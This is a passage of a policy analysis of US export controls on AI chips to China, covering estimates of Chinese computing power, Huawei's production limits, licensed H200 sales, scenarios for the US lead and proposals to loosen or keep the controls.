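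Rented capacity is the largest item and the least certain. Zakaria started from known projects, above all a cluster that ByteDance uses in Johor, Malaysia, and then applied a multiplier to account for undiscovered ones. An independent analysis, *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, estimates that about 9 million H100 equivalents are available to rent worldwide. It starts from the roughly 20 million sold from 2022 through 2025 and subtracts sales to China, sales to companies with no cloud business, and chips set aside for leading US labs. If Zakaria's median is right, Chinese customers were using about a ninth of the rentable chips. The November 2026 rule now requires licenses for much of this trade.

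ChinaTalk cautions that Chinese developers probably can't use the rented chips for large training runs because the data centers are too far away. This seems to overstate the problem of distance, since the chips in a training run have to exchange data quickly with one another but not with the developer. Chinese limits on sending user data abroad may be a bigger obstacle.

There are two rough checks on the total. Nick Corvino, writing for ChinaTalk a day after Zakaria, estimated how much computing power China's AI industry would need for its work and also got 2.8 million. The two had not shared numbers beforehand, but Corvino's method involves a lot of guesswork, so the agreement may be luck. A reader then pointed to a speech in which a Chinese official put the country's AI computing power at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. If the official meant 16-bit arithmetic, that is about 1.6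 million H100 equivalents, fairly close to the 1.8 million that Zakaria's figures give for chips inside China. The total would be only half as much for 8-bit arithmetic.

China's share of the world's AI computing power depends on what is counted. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent at the end of 2025, excluding diverted chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records and finds that about 10 percent of the computing power sold since 2022 ended up in China, including chips made there, and 72 percent in the United States. Including rented capacity raises China's share to about 14 percent. These figures will date quickly because the computing power of newly sold chips doubles every nine months, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

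### What limits Chinese production

Epoch AI's study of Huawei's prospects estimates that the company will make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equivalent in computing power to 880,000 Nvidia H100s. It projects that Nvidia will make 5.9 million chips, equivalent to 23 million H100s. Huawei's total computing power would be less than 4 percent of Nvidia's, or 6 percent at the top of the estimated range.

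High-bandwidth memory is the tightest limit on China's production of AI chips for now. It consists of stacked memory dies connected to the processor by thousands of fine wires. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron supply Nvidia, while China's CXMT and the smaller XMC have only begun to produce it in quantity. Chinese companies bought about 13 million stacks in late 2024, just before the United States cut off sales, and Huawei will probably use up its share this year.

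Huawei's 2026 chips reflect the shortage. Half of them, about 750,000, use slower, more plentiful memory, so they suit mainly the stage of inference in which a model reads the user's prompt. Another 510,000 rely on foreign high-bandwidth memory that Huawei stockpiled or that smugglers brought in. Only about 240,000 have high-bandwidth memory from a Chinese supplier.

Chinese factories are also behind in making the processors. SMIC, the country's leading chip manufacturer, cannot buy the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns. It uses older machines and exposes the same layer several times, which is slower and causes more faults. Its best process fits 113 million transistors into a square millimeter, about half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for its Rubin chips.

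Larger chips are more likely to have defects. Suppose 70 percent of dies work when they measure 137 square millimeters, the size of a Huawei phone chip. The chance of avoiding a defect falls exponentially with area, so only about 12 percent of 800-square-millimeter dies would work (0.7 to the power of 800/137). This is probably why Huawei gave its new Ascend 950 two dies of about 400 square millimeters each, down from about 665 in the older 910C. The smaller dies make the 950 slower than the 910C, with about half the arithmetic speed of an H100. The Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025) cites estimates that between 5 and 20 percent of Huawei's AI chips are usable, and puts the figure for Blackwells at 60 to 80 percent.

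Memory should constrain Huawei less over the next two years. If Huawei had only Chinese high-bandwidth memory in 2026, Nvidia would have 73 times as much memory and get 2.7 times as much computing power from each gigabyte, so it would produce nearly 200 times as much computing power in total. Epoch AI expects the memory gap to shrink to 11 times by 2028, but Nvidia would then get 9 times as much computing power from each gigabyte, so it would still produce about 100 times as much in total. Even on optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory, Huawei would make 12 to 18 million H100 equivalents in 2030, less than a fifth of what Nvidia should make in 2028. Huawei hopes to get around its factories' limits by stacking processor dies, but it doesn't plan to do this with an AI chip until 2030.

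Forecasters have underestimated Huawei before. In June 2025 the Commerce Department expected China to make 200,000 AI chips that year. McGuire used 800,000 for Huawei alone as a deliberately extreme case, double the highest public estimate. The research firm IDC later counted 812,000 from Huawei, out of 1.65 million from all Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60 percent*. Stockpiles explain at least some of the gap, because many of those chips contained TSMC processors and Korean memory. McGuire's broader conclusion also still holds, since even in the extreme case Huawei would have made only about 5 percent as much computing power as Nvidia. But the Commerce Department's estimate for China was too low by a factor of about eight, which is a good reason not to rely on the exact ratios.

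### The approved chips and a year of Huawei's output

BIS approved the sale of 879,868 advanced chips to Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, according to Mathur, in *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China*. If all of them were H200s, their combined computing power would be:

879,868 chips × 15,800 TPP ≈ 13.9 billion TPP

Huawei is estimated to produce 880,000 H100 equivalents in all of 2026, which is also 13.9 billion TPP. BIS therefore approved about as much computing power in six months as China's largest chip designer is expected to produce in a year.

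The 13.9 billion is a minimum because some of the approved chips were AMD MI325Xs, which have a higher TPP of about 20,900. Mathur lists three AMD approvals of roughly 75,000 chips each. Counting those 225,000 chips at the higher TPP brings the total to about 15 billion. If every approved chip had been an MI325X, the total would be 18.4 billion.

The comparison is similar for memory bandwidth, which matters more for inference. If the approved chips were all H200s, at 4.8 terabytes per second each, they would provide about 4.2 million terabytes per second, compared with about 3.9 million from Huawei's mix of chips for 2026. In practice, the Nvidia chips would probably be more useful than either comparison implies, because Huawei's software is much less mature. McGuire cites DeepSeek researchers who found that the Ascend 910C performed only 60 percent as well as an H100, a larger gap than the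 chips' specifications suggest.

*New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s*, an earlier paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, equated 900,000 H200s with about two years of Chinese production. It relied on production estimates of 227,400 to 606,400 H100 equivalents a year, which now look too low. On the newer figures, the approved chips equal one year of Huawei's output, and perhaps eight months of China's total output if other Chinese designers together make half as much as Huawei.

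Most of the approved chips did not arrive in China. Nvidia's $2.4 billion of licensed sales in the quarter to October would amount to 80,000 H200s at about $30,000 each, the price IAPS used to estimate the export fee. That is 9 percent of the number approved, and about as much computing power as Huawei has in its data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, which Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts at 81,000 H100 equivalents.

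The applications give some idea of how many chips could be sold to China under looser licensing. Companies asked to sell 3.4 million chips over the same six months, according to The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China*. If all were H200s, they would total about 54 billion TPP, nearly four times Huawei's output for the year. Actual demand may have been lower, because applicants who expect cuts have a reason to ask for more than they need.

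### How sales would change the US lead

The most detailed published scenarios come from the Institute for Progress, which estimated in October 2025 how sales would affect the distribution of chips made in 2026. At the time, Nvidia wanted to sell China the B30A, a smaller Blackwell chip with half the B300's performance at about half the price. The calculation is simple enough to reproduce:

US lead = computing power that goes to US buyers ÷ (Chinese production + US chips that reach China)

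The think tank assumed that US companies would produce the equivalent of 6.89 million B300s and Chinese companies the equivalent of 167,000. It also assumed that American buyers would take 75 percent of the US chips that did not go to China, and buyers in partner countries the rest. If no US chips were sold or smuggled to China, the US would add about 31 times as much computing power as China (0.75 × 6.89 million ÷ 167,000).

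If China bought 26 percent of Nvidia's planned output, matching its share of Nvidia's revenue before the 2022 controls, it would get about 1.13 million B300 equivalents, nearly seven times its own production. The lead would fall to 4.0 if Nvidia could make extra chips to replace them, and to 3.3 if it couldn't, because American buyers would then get fewer. In the table, the lower figure in each range for the smuggling and B30A cases assumes that Nvidia can't make extra chips.

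| Scenario for chips made in 2026 | US lead over China |
|---|---|
| No sales and no smuggling | 31 |
| No sales, but China smuggles in 4% of US output | 11.2 to 11.7 |
| China buys 26% of Nvidia's planned output as B30As | 3.3 to 4.0 |
| China buys 45% of Nvidia's planned output as B30As | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| China buys 45% of the whole US industry's planned output | 0.9 to 1.6 |
| Unrestricted H200 sales (December 2025 estimate) | 1.2 to 6.7 |

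A value below 1 means that China would get more than the United States. The H200 estimate comes from the think tank's later report and has a different starting point, a US lead of 21 to 49 times with no sales or smuggling. That range is wide because Blackwell chips can do 4-bit arithmetic three times as fast as 8-bit arithmetic, and H200s cannot do it at all. Few American developers had learned to use 4-bit numbers widely in late 2025, but if they do, their Blackwells will be worth much more relative to China's H200s.

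The number of chips that reach China has by far the largest effect on the US lead, because China makes so few of its own. Smuggling only 4 percent of US output cuts the lead from 31 times to less than 12, a larger proportional drop than the one caused by raising the share from 26 to 45 percent in the sales scenarios. Whether supply can expand has less effect on the ratio, though it matters a great deal to American buyers waiting for chips. Some evidence suggests that Chinese and US buyers compete for supply. According to the Institute for Progress, when Nvidia stopped making H200s for China in early 2026, it moved the capacity to its Vera Rubin chips for US customers.

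The scenarios also assume that US chips would add to Chinese production instead of replacing it. That is reasonable while Chinese companies want more chips than they can get. It would be less reasonable if Huawei had chips it could not sell, or if foreign competition led it to delay new factories.

The scenarios' least accurate assumption so far is that Beijing would let the chips in. The Institute for Progress thought China's import restrictions would probably be short-lived, and McGuire called China's refusal of H20s "almost certainly a negotiating tactic". A year later, China had taken only a small part of what BIS approved. The scenarios were poor forecasts of 2026, but they are still useful as estimates of what could happen if both governments allowed the trade.

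Epoch AI's newer estimates are that Nvidia makes 23 million H100 equivalents and Huawei 880,000. If Nvidia still accounts for 63 percent of US production and other Chinese designers make half as much as Huawei, as the think tank assumes, the starting lead, without sales or smuggling, changes to about 21. If US supply could expand to make up for the sales, delivering all the approved chips would reduce the lead to about 12, and delivering the 3.4 million in the applications would reduce it to about 6. The 80,000 that may have shipped reduce it to about 20.

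The Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues that the important question is whether China gets a few hundred thousand H200s or several million, and much of the debate over which model to allow overlooks this. In McGuire's scenario, China buys 3 million in 2026, which would give it more computing power than it could produce itself in any year until at least 2028. If four large Chinese companies shared those chips equally, each could build a data center with 750,000 H200s. When McGuire wrote, that would have been almost three times the size of the largest data center in the world. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee now has well over a million H100 equivalents, so the same data center would be about two-thirds its size.

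### From computing power to better AI

Developers use chips to try out new ideas as well as to train and run models. The Carnegie Endowment notes that OpenAI used most of its computing power in 2024 for research rather than for training or running its public models. It also argues that an advantage in chips compounds, because more chips lead to better products, which bring in revenue for more chips. China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic together, according to Epoch AI, though lower prices and tougher competition in China could account for some of the gap.

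The best Chinese models are some months behind the best American ones, a much smaller gap than the one in chips. McGuire reports that the computing power behind the largest training runs has grown about 4.2 times a year since 2018. At that rate, a country with one-seventh as much computing power, roughly China's position since 2022, would be about 16 months behind if only computing power mattered. The comparison is crude because a country can concentrate its chips on one training run, but Chinese developers still seem to be doing better than one would expect from their supply of chips.

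Chinese AI companies nonetheless complain constantly about a shortage of computing power. DeepSeek has repeatedly called computing power its biggest constraint, most recently, according to McGuire, in a December 2025 technical paper. According to Epoch AI, it also tried to train a model called R2 on Huawei chips with help from Huawei's engineers, but went back to Nvidia chips when it could not complete a run. The food-delivery company Meituan, however, claims to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines whether this is plausible. If the claim is true, Chinese hardware can handle large training runs, but at a scale far below that of the largest American clusters.

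What Chinese companies pay for chips is stronger evidence that they need them than their complaints about shortages, because companies don't usually spend this much on something they can do without. They may complain even when chips are not their main problem, since a shortage explains why a rival is ahead and helps in asking Beijing for permission to import. Epoch AI lists one case in which smugglers resold about 2,000 chips for $103 million, about twice the manufacturer's price of $50 million. Moonshot AI, another leading Chinese developer, signed a $150 million lease for B300s before the November 2026 rule led it to cancel, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms*.

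Skeptics of the controls reply that better methods can make up for missing chips, usually citing DeepSeek, which matched the efficiency of its American competitors in early 2025. Better software can help a great deal. In one test that Epoch AI cites, changing the program that ran a model on a rack of Nvidia chips increased output nearly fivefold. A shortage also gives Chinese engineers a strong reason to look for such savings, and their work on Huawei chips may help Huawei improve its own software.

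More efficient methods do little to close the gap in computing power, because American developers can use them too. If a new technique makes every chip twice as productive, a company with ten times as many chips still has ten times as much effective computing power. It can also run more experiments, so it is more likely to find the next technique. Efficiency could help close the gap if Chinese developers kept their methods secret, but they tend to publish them.

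But the reply only works if the goal is to stay ahead. Better methods steadily reduce the number of chips needed to reach a given level of ability, so China can reach that level later even if the United States is still far ahead. If the worry is a specific capability, such as finding flaws in software, the controls can delay it but probably can't prevent it. The value of a delay of some months depends on what the United States does with the time.

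### Military and intelligence uses

The same reasoning applies more strongly to the aim of keeping chips from China's military. An eight-chip H200 server has 1,128 gigabytes of memory, just enough to hold a model with a trillion parameters at 8 bits each. An intelligence agency could run a capable published model on a few such servers. A few servers would be easy to divert from an order of 75,000 chips, so national totals are a poor guide to whether the agency has them.

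The buyers' names don't show whether the chips would go to military use either. Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and the carmaker BYD, all on a Pentagon list of companies with alleged military backing, received approval for 272,000 chips, 31 percent of the total. McGuire called this "astonishing", according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*. Being on the list means that the Pentagon sees ties between a company and the military, but these companies also run some of China's largest consumer services and could easily use all the chips for those. A company that is not on the list could also rent its chips to a military customer. The license conditions forbid that, but IAPS doubts that BIS could detect it.

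Large numbers of chips would matter more if China's military wanted to train its own advanced models or run many copies of a model at once. It would then need the same scarce hardware as China's commercial developers, and limits on total sales would force the government to choose which to supply.

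## Removing the controls

Removing the controls could mean ending the license requirement for every country, ending it for every country except China, or raising the performance threshold for requiring a license as technology advances, so that older chips no longer need one. Most prominent advocates of more sales to China favor some version of the rising threshold.

### Ending the license requirement

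To end the controls everywhere, BIS would delete entries 3A090 and 4A090 from its list, along with the foreign direct product rule that applies them to chips made in Taiwan. The best-known advocates of chip sales do not ask for this. In a December 1 statement to House members, printed in The Business Times' *‘I take full responsibility’*, Jensen Huang conceded that the government should not permit every sale and that national security "must set the boundaries". Rostoum, a fellow at the Center for European Policy Analysis, comes closer to asking for removal, arguing that controls may buy time but can't stop China, and that the United States should work on its own resilience instead. Open support for selling China the best chips is fairly new. When the administration asked for comments on its AI strategy in March 2025, no major technology company suggested it, according to Phenomenal World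 (2025).

Ending the controls everywhere except China would free buyers in the Gulf and Southeast Asia from them. The government moved toward this option in May 2025, when it stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule, but moved away from it in November 2026, when it added license requirements for several more countries. The AI OVERWATCH Act contains a partial version of the option. According to Khawam, it would exempt US cloud providers from some licenses for countries outside the restricted list if the providers meet security standards and keep ownership and control of the chips.

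The trouble with this version is that chips sold to third countries do not always stay there. In ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand*, McGuire says Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia ranked third, fourth, fifth and eighth in the world for AI chip imports relative to the size of their economies. The government would also have to keep the rule that covers Chinese-headquartered companies abroad. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs*, former National Security Council official Feith (2026) said Chinese companies had apparently used foreign subsidiaries to get advanced US chips for months while that rule was in doubt.

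### Raising the threshold over time

According to Woodhouse's critical essay *The AI Race With China Is a Lie*, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wants Nvidia to be free to sell Chinese companies everything but its latest generation of chips. ITIF's proposed fixed wait of six or twelve months after a chip's release would work similarly. Nvidia now takes a vaguer position. Business Today's *Nvidia creates new security and compliance roles* reports that the company would let Congress and the administration decide which chips may go to countries of concern, how many, and how to adjust the limits as technology develops.

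There is a reasonable case for adjusting the controls somewhat. A threshold that covers only the best chips in one year will cover ordinary ones a few years later, and restricting those reduces sales without protecting much. But the results depend heavily on how the threshold changes.

BIS could keep the threshold at a constant share of the best chip's TPP. The 4,800 threshold was about 30 percent of the H100's 15,800 when BIS adopted it in 2023. The same share of the Blackwell B200's 36,000 is about 10,900, so the H200, at 15,800, would still need a license. It would no longer need one once the best chip on sale reached about 52,000, which is only 45 percent more than the B200. Nvidia's Rubin chips are well above that level.

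A rule based on age or generation would remove controls on even more chips. Nvidia has been selling Blackwells for well over a year, so ITIF's waiting period would already have ended for the first of them. Sacks's rule would also free Blackwells, now that Rubin is on the market. But Trump told reporters on November 29 that China should not have Blackwells, according to The Straits Times' *US to tighten controls if chips reached China*.

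Under a rising threshold, Chinese companies could buy a newer generation of chips every year or two, in any quantity, and their older chips would still run as fast as before. The rule would therefore not protect the US lead in total computing power unless the government also capped the number sold. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, told CNN that any advanced chips that had reached China would soon be outdated, which is some reassurance when the chips come from a single leak.

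The AI OVERWATCH Act would do nearly the opposite, making chips harder to sell with each generation. It would fix the thresholds for at least 24 months after the administration sends Congress a national AI strategy. It would also ban sales to China of any chip first marketed after January 1, 2026, that meets the processing thresholds for H200-class chips, even if it is no better than an H200.

### What other laws would still stop

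Some sales would remain illegal even without advanced chip controls. Embargoes and sanctions would still block nearly all sales to Iran, North Korea and Russia. Sales to companies on the Entity List would still need a license, although the list alone might not cover chips shipped directly from Taiwan. BIS has written special foreign direct product rules for Huawei and some other listed companies, and it might have to extend them to the rest.

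A separate rule requires a license when the seller knows that products on a BIS list are for China's military, and a stricter one covers military intelligence. For the first rule to cover the newly decontrolled chips, BIS would have to make sure they were on its list.

Suppose a Chinese cloud company that is not on the Entity List orders 50,000 H200s. Most of its customers are shops, banks and game studios, but it also sells computing services to the army. Treasury sanctions would not stop the sale unless Treasury had blocked the company by name. The Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies would not stop it either, because the list mainly restricts what the Pentagon may buy.

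The remaining restriction is the military end-use rule, which depends on what the seller knows. The law treats awareness of a high probability as knowledge, so a seller can't avoid the rule by ignoring warning signs. But it is unclear how the rule applies to a seller who knows only that the buyer has some military customers, because the same machines can host an army's payroll and a chatbot for shoppers. The buyer will say that the order is for its commercial business, which may well be true when it signs. If the army later rents time on the chips, no export or resale takes place.

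| Form of removal | Could the cloud company buy H200s? | Could it buy Blackwells? |
|---|---|---|
| Every destination | Yes, unless the seller knows they are for the military | Yes, with the same exception |
| Everywhere except China | Only with a license | Only with a license |
| All but the latest generation | Yes, unless the seller knows they are for the military | Yes, now that Rubin is on sale, with the same exception |
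| ITIF's lists and fixed wait | Yes, unless the Pentagon has listed the company | Yes, after the wait, unless the Pentagon has listed the company |

The example is realistic. According to the Associated Press' *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026), the Pentagon says that Tencent, one of China's largest cloud providers, has ties to the Chinese military, and BIS approved the sale of 150,000 chips to Tencent and its subsidiaries. The license requirement therefore does not guarantee that such a buyer will be denied chips, but it lets BIS set conditions and gives officials a chance to object before the chips leave.

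ITIF's proposal is stricter than current policy for some of the biggest buyers. ITIF would bar US companies from selling any chips to organizations that threaten national security, and it suggests using the Entity List and the Pentagon's list to identify them. Using the Pentagon's list would cut off Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD from all US chips. That would also weaken ITIF's case for selling, since these are some of the companies whose dependence on US chips would matter most.

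Every version that opens China to sales would rely more on lists of named companies, and the government has been slow to add names. In June 2026 Feith testified that Entity List additions were on course for their lowest annual total in a decade. BIS had briefly extended the list to companies at least half owned by a listed one, but the administration shelved that rule after Beijing threatened to retaliate, so a listed company can often buy through a subsidiary. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* cites reports that the Commerce Department stalled for months on listing the Singapore-based cloud company Megaspeed, despite pressure from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and acted on November 23 only after a scandal.

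### Whether Chinese companies would choose US chips

According to Khawam, Sacks supports selling because he thinks the United States is better off with Chinese AI running on American chips, which preserves US leverage, than with China building its own. Huang makes a similar case. For this argument to hold, Chinese companies must prefer US chips, and using those chips must tie Chinese developers to US software. That dependence must either hold back Chinese chipmakers or give Washington some power over China. The benefits must also outweigh the added risk to US security.

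Chinese companies want the chips. Nvidia and AMD applied to sell them 3.4 million of them, and smugglers have charged about double the normal price. According to Khawam, Alibaba's top AI scientist said at a conference in January that there was at most a 20 percent chance that the world's leading AI company would be Chinese within five years, mainly because of the shortage of computing power.

The obstacle is the Chinese government, which has blocked most licensed imports and has reportedly made companies buy domestic chips alongside foreign ones. Wei Shaojun, vice chairman of the China Semiconductor Industry Association, told state media that China would import chips "to catch up better" and eventually take the lead. A government with that plan will allow imports while they are useful and restrict them once Chinese factories can do more. Chinese companies' preferences matter much less if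 Beijing decides how many chips they may buy.

The claim about software is stronger. Most AI developers have spent years writing programs for CUDA, Nvidia's software platform, and moving to another company's chips means rewriting and retuning that code. DeepSeek's return to Nvidia after its failed training run on Huawei chips suggests that switching is hard even for very good engineers.

Chinese developers can switch to domestic chips. Zhipu built its GLM-5 model entirely on them, according to Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (2026), which compares the model's coding ability to that of Anthropic's tools. Large companies can also write software for both US and Chinese chips, and Beijing's purchasing rules give them a reason to do so.

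Supporters of sales tend to cite Chinese successes of this kind as evidence that the controls do not work. That argument is in tension with the claim about dependence, because if Huawei's chips are good enough to make the controls pointless, Chinese developers can also fall back on them when Washington threatens to cut off supply. Both claims can be partly true, since American chips can be much better than Huawei's without being indispensable, but then the dependence is mild.

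Depending on US chips also does not mean depending on other US products. Feith argues that market share in China is the wrong measure of success, because Chinese companies could use US chips to train better models and build stronger cloud services, then sell both to other countries. Huang wants the world to build its AI on American infrastructure, and he warns against repeating the US mistake in 5G, where Huawei took the lead. But Huawei was buying American chips freely while it built its 5G business, so the comparison does little to support his case.

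### Whether controls speed up Chinese self-reliance

Huang told the House members that restricting US suppliers can give Huawei a protected home market to grow in. There is good evidence that the controls helped Huawei find customers. A Tech Policy Press article describes how Chinese companies, unsure whether they could keep buying US technology, put more effort into domestic alternatives, while Huawei expanded its research and production. Huawei executives have acknowledged that US policy played a part. Lawfare cites Federal Reserve research finding that some Chinese companies also turned to Chinese suppliers after US restrictions.

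Chinese state media make the same argument. In November, Global Times' *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (2026) reported experts' warnings that US pressure could speed up China's move to domestic chips. The article adds little support for the argument, since Beijing would like Washington to believe that controls backfire whether or not they do.

Beijing was pursuing self-reliance long before the controls. It set up a national chip industry fund in 2014, and its Made in China 2025 plan, published in 2015, called for much greater domestic production of key technologies. Feith points out that China also became a leader or self-sufficient in high-speed rail, solar panels, batteries, electric cars and drones, none of which faced comparable US export controls. Lifting the chip controls would be unlikely to end China's effort to make its own chips.

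Export controls did not cause China's policy of chip self-reliance, which dates from 2015, but they may still have made it work better. A chipmaker needs customers who will put up with its early products, and Chinese AI companies preferred Nvidia's. By restricting Nvidia's sales, the controls gave Chinese chipmakers those customers. The breadth of the rules probably helped too, because a company they do not yet cover may reasonably prepare for the day they do. Triolo, in *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework*, questions whether controls that began as protection for a narrow set of technologies have spread to large parts of the chip and computing industries.

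US chip sales would take few customers from Huawei now, as long as it can sell every chip it makes. They might still slow it by lowering prices, which would leave it less money for research, or by discouraging investment in new factories. Beijing seems to worry about this, since protecting domestic chipmakers is one likely reason it is blocking the imports. The blockade is therefore some evidence that US sales would hurt Huawei. It is also very strong evidence that Beijing would prevent that harm by keeping the chips out.

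Feith and Huang can both be partly right about Huawei. Feith says it is falling further behind Nvidia, which is true of the quality of its chips, while Huang is worried about its growing size. The chip controls gave Huawei customers, while the controls on chipmaking machines limited what it could make for them. A government could drop the chip controls and keep the machine controls, which is the most sensible combination for anyone who accepts the dependence argument. Secretary of State Marco Rubio called the machine controls crucial to the US lead in Senate testimony in June, according to ABC News' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026). But the machine controls have large gaps. Feith says China still buys enormous volumes of equipment from Japanese and Dutch suppliers, and from US companies that ship from abroad.

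Rhodium Group's scenarios give a rough test of how much the effect on self-reliance matters. In the looser scenario, Chinese companies rent US computing power through large American cloud providers. In the stricter one, the US government cracks down on smuggling and remote access and withdraws the H200 licenses. The table shows the 2030 ratio of computing power in the United States to the total available to Chinese companies.

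| US policy | If Chinese chipmakers struggle | If Chinese chipmakers do well |
|---|---|---|
| Looser | 5 times | 3 times |
| Stricter | 17 times | 5 times |

Even if Chinese chipmakers did well only because of strict controls and would struggle without them, an assumption very generous to supporters of sales, the US lead in 2030 would be 5 times under either policy. In 2027 it would be 12 times under the stricter policy and 7 times under the looser one. Strict controls would therefore leave the United States no worse off by this measure until at least 2030. Supporters of sales could still be right over a longer period, because the strong Chinese industry that developed under strict controls would keep growing. But the looser scenario involves only rented chips, and unlimited sales would probably reduce the lead further.

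### Leverage over China

The leverage Sacks describes is different from slowing Huawei down, and it has a precedent. Huawei depended on TSMC to make its phone chips. When the United States cut off that supply in 2020, Huawei's phone business collapsed, and its revenue fell by more than a quarter the next year.

Huawei then worked with Chinese manufacturers to replace the supplies it had lost, and it is now Nvidia's main rival in China. Such leverage is hard to use twice, because buyers who see it used have a reason to find other suppliers. China saw the US government stop and restart sales of Nvidia's H20 chip within a few months.

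Cutting off AI chips would still hurt China. Chips already there would keep working, but new chips improve so fast in computing power that a buyer who got no more would fall well behind within a year or two. It is less clear whether Washington would carry out a threat to cut off sales, since China has leverage of its own and the administration gave way to it over the Entity List rule on subsidiaries. Renting computing power to Chinese companies would give the United States more leverage over them than selling them chips, because a data center's owner can end a customer's access in a day.

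### Nvidia's shift and its critics in Congress

Huang lobbied for years for looser controls, but Nvidia's position changed in late 2026. Huang resigned in November after news of a relationship with an executive at Megaspeed, a major customer that US officials are investigating for possibly diverting chips to China. While he was away, Nvidia said it had stopped shipping H200s to China. The board reinstated him on November 23, with Trump's backing.

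On November 30 Nvidia announced new compliance measures and said it trusted Congress and the administration to set "appropriate limits" on exports to countries of concern, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony*. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia tightens export controls ahead of CEO Jensen Huang’s Congress grilling* reports that the company also backed efforts to write the rule on rented computing power into law.

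The next day, Huang still argued for selling, citing Huawei and 5G as examples. Two days later, he left both out of his prepared remarks to the Senate Banking Committee. *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026) kept the principle that the world should build its AI on American technology, but added that he "did not see clearly enough, until recently" Nvidia's place in geopolitics. Nvidia has given way on who sets the limits, but it has not said they should be tight. It made these statements while under investigation and with hostile hearings ahead, so they are weak evidence of what it will lobby for next year.

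The criticism in Congress comes from both parties, but their objections differ. In *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), Tim Scott, the committee's Republican chair, focused on smuggling, intermediaries and remote access. If advanced chips are going to China, he said, "that door must be slammed shut". Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, also attacked the lawful sales, accusing Huang of raising Nvidia's profits at the expense of national security and asking why the government had let him.

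Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, accused Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang of "willful blindness" to the security risks of the company's chips, according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026). Mast also wrote the AI OVERWATCH Act, which his committee approved 42 to 2. Critics such as Mast have mostly focused on Huang's conduct and the security risks, and have said much less about whether sales would make China dependent. Michael McCaul, a retiring Republican and former chair of the committee, expects the next Congress to tighten the controls.

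### Security risk and the pace of AI

The best argument that sales would add little risk is that China's military can probably already get the few servers it needs to run a published model. Feith cites a Reuters report that two Chinese universities with military links bought servers from Supermicro, a large Nvidia customer, although both were on the Entity List. Removing the controls would change little for buyers on that scale, but a great deal for anyone who wanted tens of thousands of chips, which are much harder to smuggle to one place.

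The risk from larger sales depends on how powerful AI is likely to become, and how soon. When Trump returned to office, ICLE's *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors* identified predictions about timing as the main issue in the dispute. In February 2026, Brookings made its case for looser controls conditional on such a prediction. It took up a question from Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, and Tal Feldman about whether AI would accelerate toward superintelligence (AI that substantially surpasses people at all cognitive tasks) or level off for a long time.

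Brookings accepted that a blockade might make sense if superintelligence were close and only US chips could produce it, because delaying China by a few years could give the United States a permanent advantage. But it judged that scaling, or improving models with more data and computing power, seemed to have "hit a wall", that leading models were becoming hard to tell apart, and that future progress would come from useful applications. On this view, strict controls would cost US companies sales without securing a decisive lead.

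The prediction of a plateau was wrong. AI has advanced quickly since February, and within months Anthropic's Mythos model showed how powerful AI could become at hacking. AI companies also use their models to help build the next ones. Rhodium Group thinks models can't yet build their successors without human help, but may be able to soon. Even Nvidia's chairman, Harvey Jones, called the emergence of superintelligence an unprecedented challenge for national security in a company press release in November.

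The Brookings argument depends on superintelligence not being imminent. That could still be true despite fast progress, but the evidence Brookings gave for it no longer holds. A government would need to be fairly confident before relying on it, because the United States could not get back the millions of chips it had sold if superintelligence turned out to be close. Keeping the controls when superintelligence is far off would lose US companies some sales and leave Huawei somewhat stronger.

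A plateau in AI capabilities would not have settled whether to remove the controls. If most of the value of AI came from applications, companies would need many chips to run them, and the H200 is very good at running them. A model can also be dangerous in a cyberattack without being superintelligent.

Another argument for keeping the controls, which Rhodium Group associates with Anthropic, is that if self-improving AI is dangerous enough that US companies should slow down, they can safely do so only if China slows down too. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this argument because it competes with the Chinese developers who would use the chips, just as Nvidia has an interest in selling them. According to Rhodium Group, Huang answers that self-improvement is another normal step in AI development. It is harder for Sacks to argue that the stakes are low. Woodhouse notes that Sacks has warned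 that the United States could lose its place as the world's leading country if it loses the AI race, and has estimated that China is only three to six months behind. If the lead is that short, a large shipment of chips could matter a great deal.

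## Licensing with a presumption of approval

A presumption of approval would keep the license requirement for chip sales to China but let each sale go ahead unless an official showed a reason to refuse it. Supporters hope US companies would earn most of what they could without controls, while the government would still have a chance to stop a dangerous sale. The policy can do both only if officials can identify dangerous sales before they have to decide.

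According to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026), BIS still presumes approval for exports to the United Arab Emirates and to countries in groups D:1 and D:4. The January 2026 rule on H200-class chips moved China only to case-by-case review.

### The scale of review policies

US rules can treat an export in seven ways, from no license requirement to an outright ban.

| Policy | Who has to make the case | If agencies disagree or know too little | Conditions |
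|---|---|---|---|
| No license required | Nobody | No agency reviews the sale | Only the general bans, such as the one on military use |
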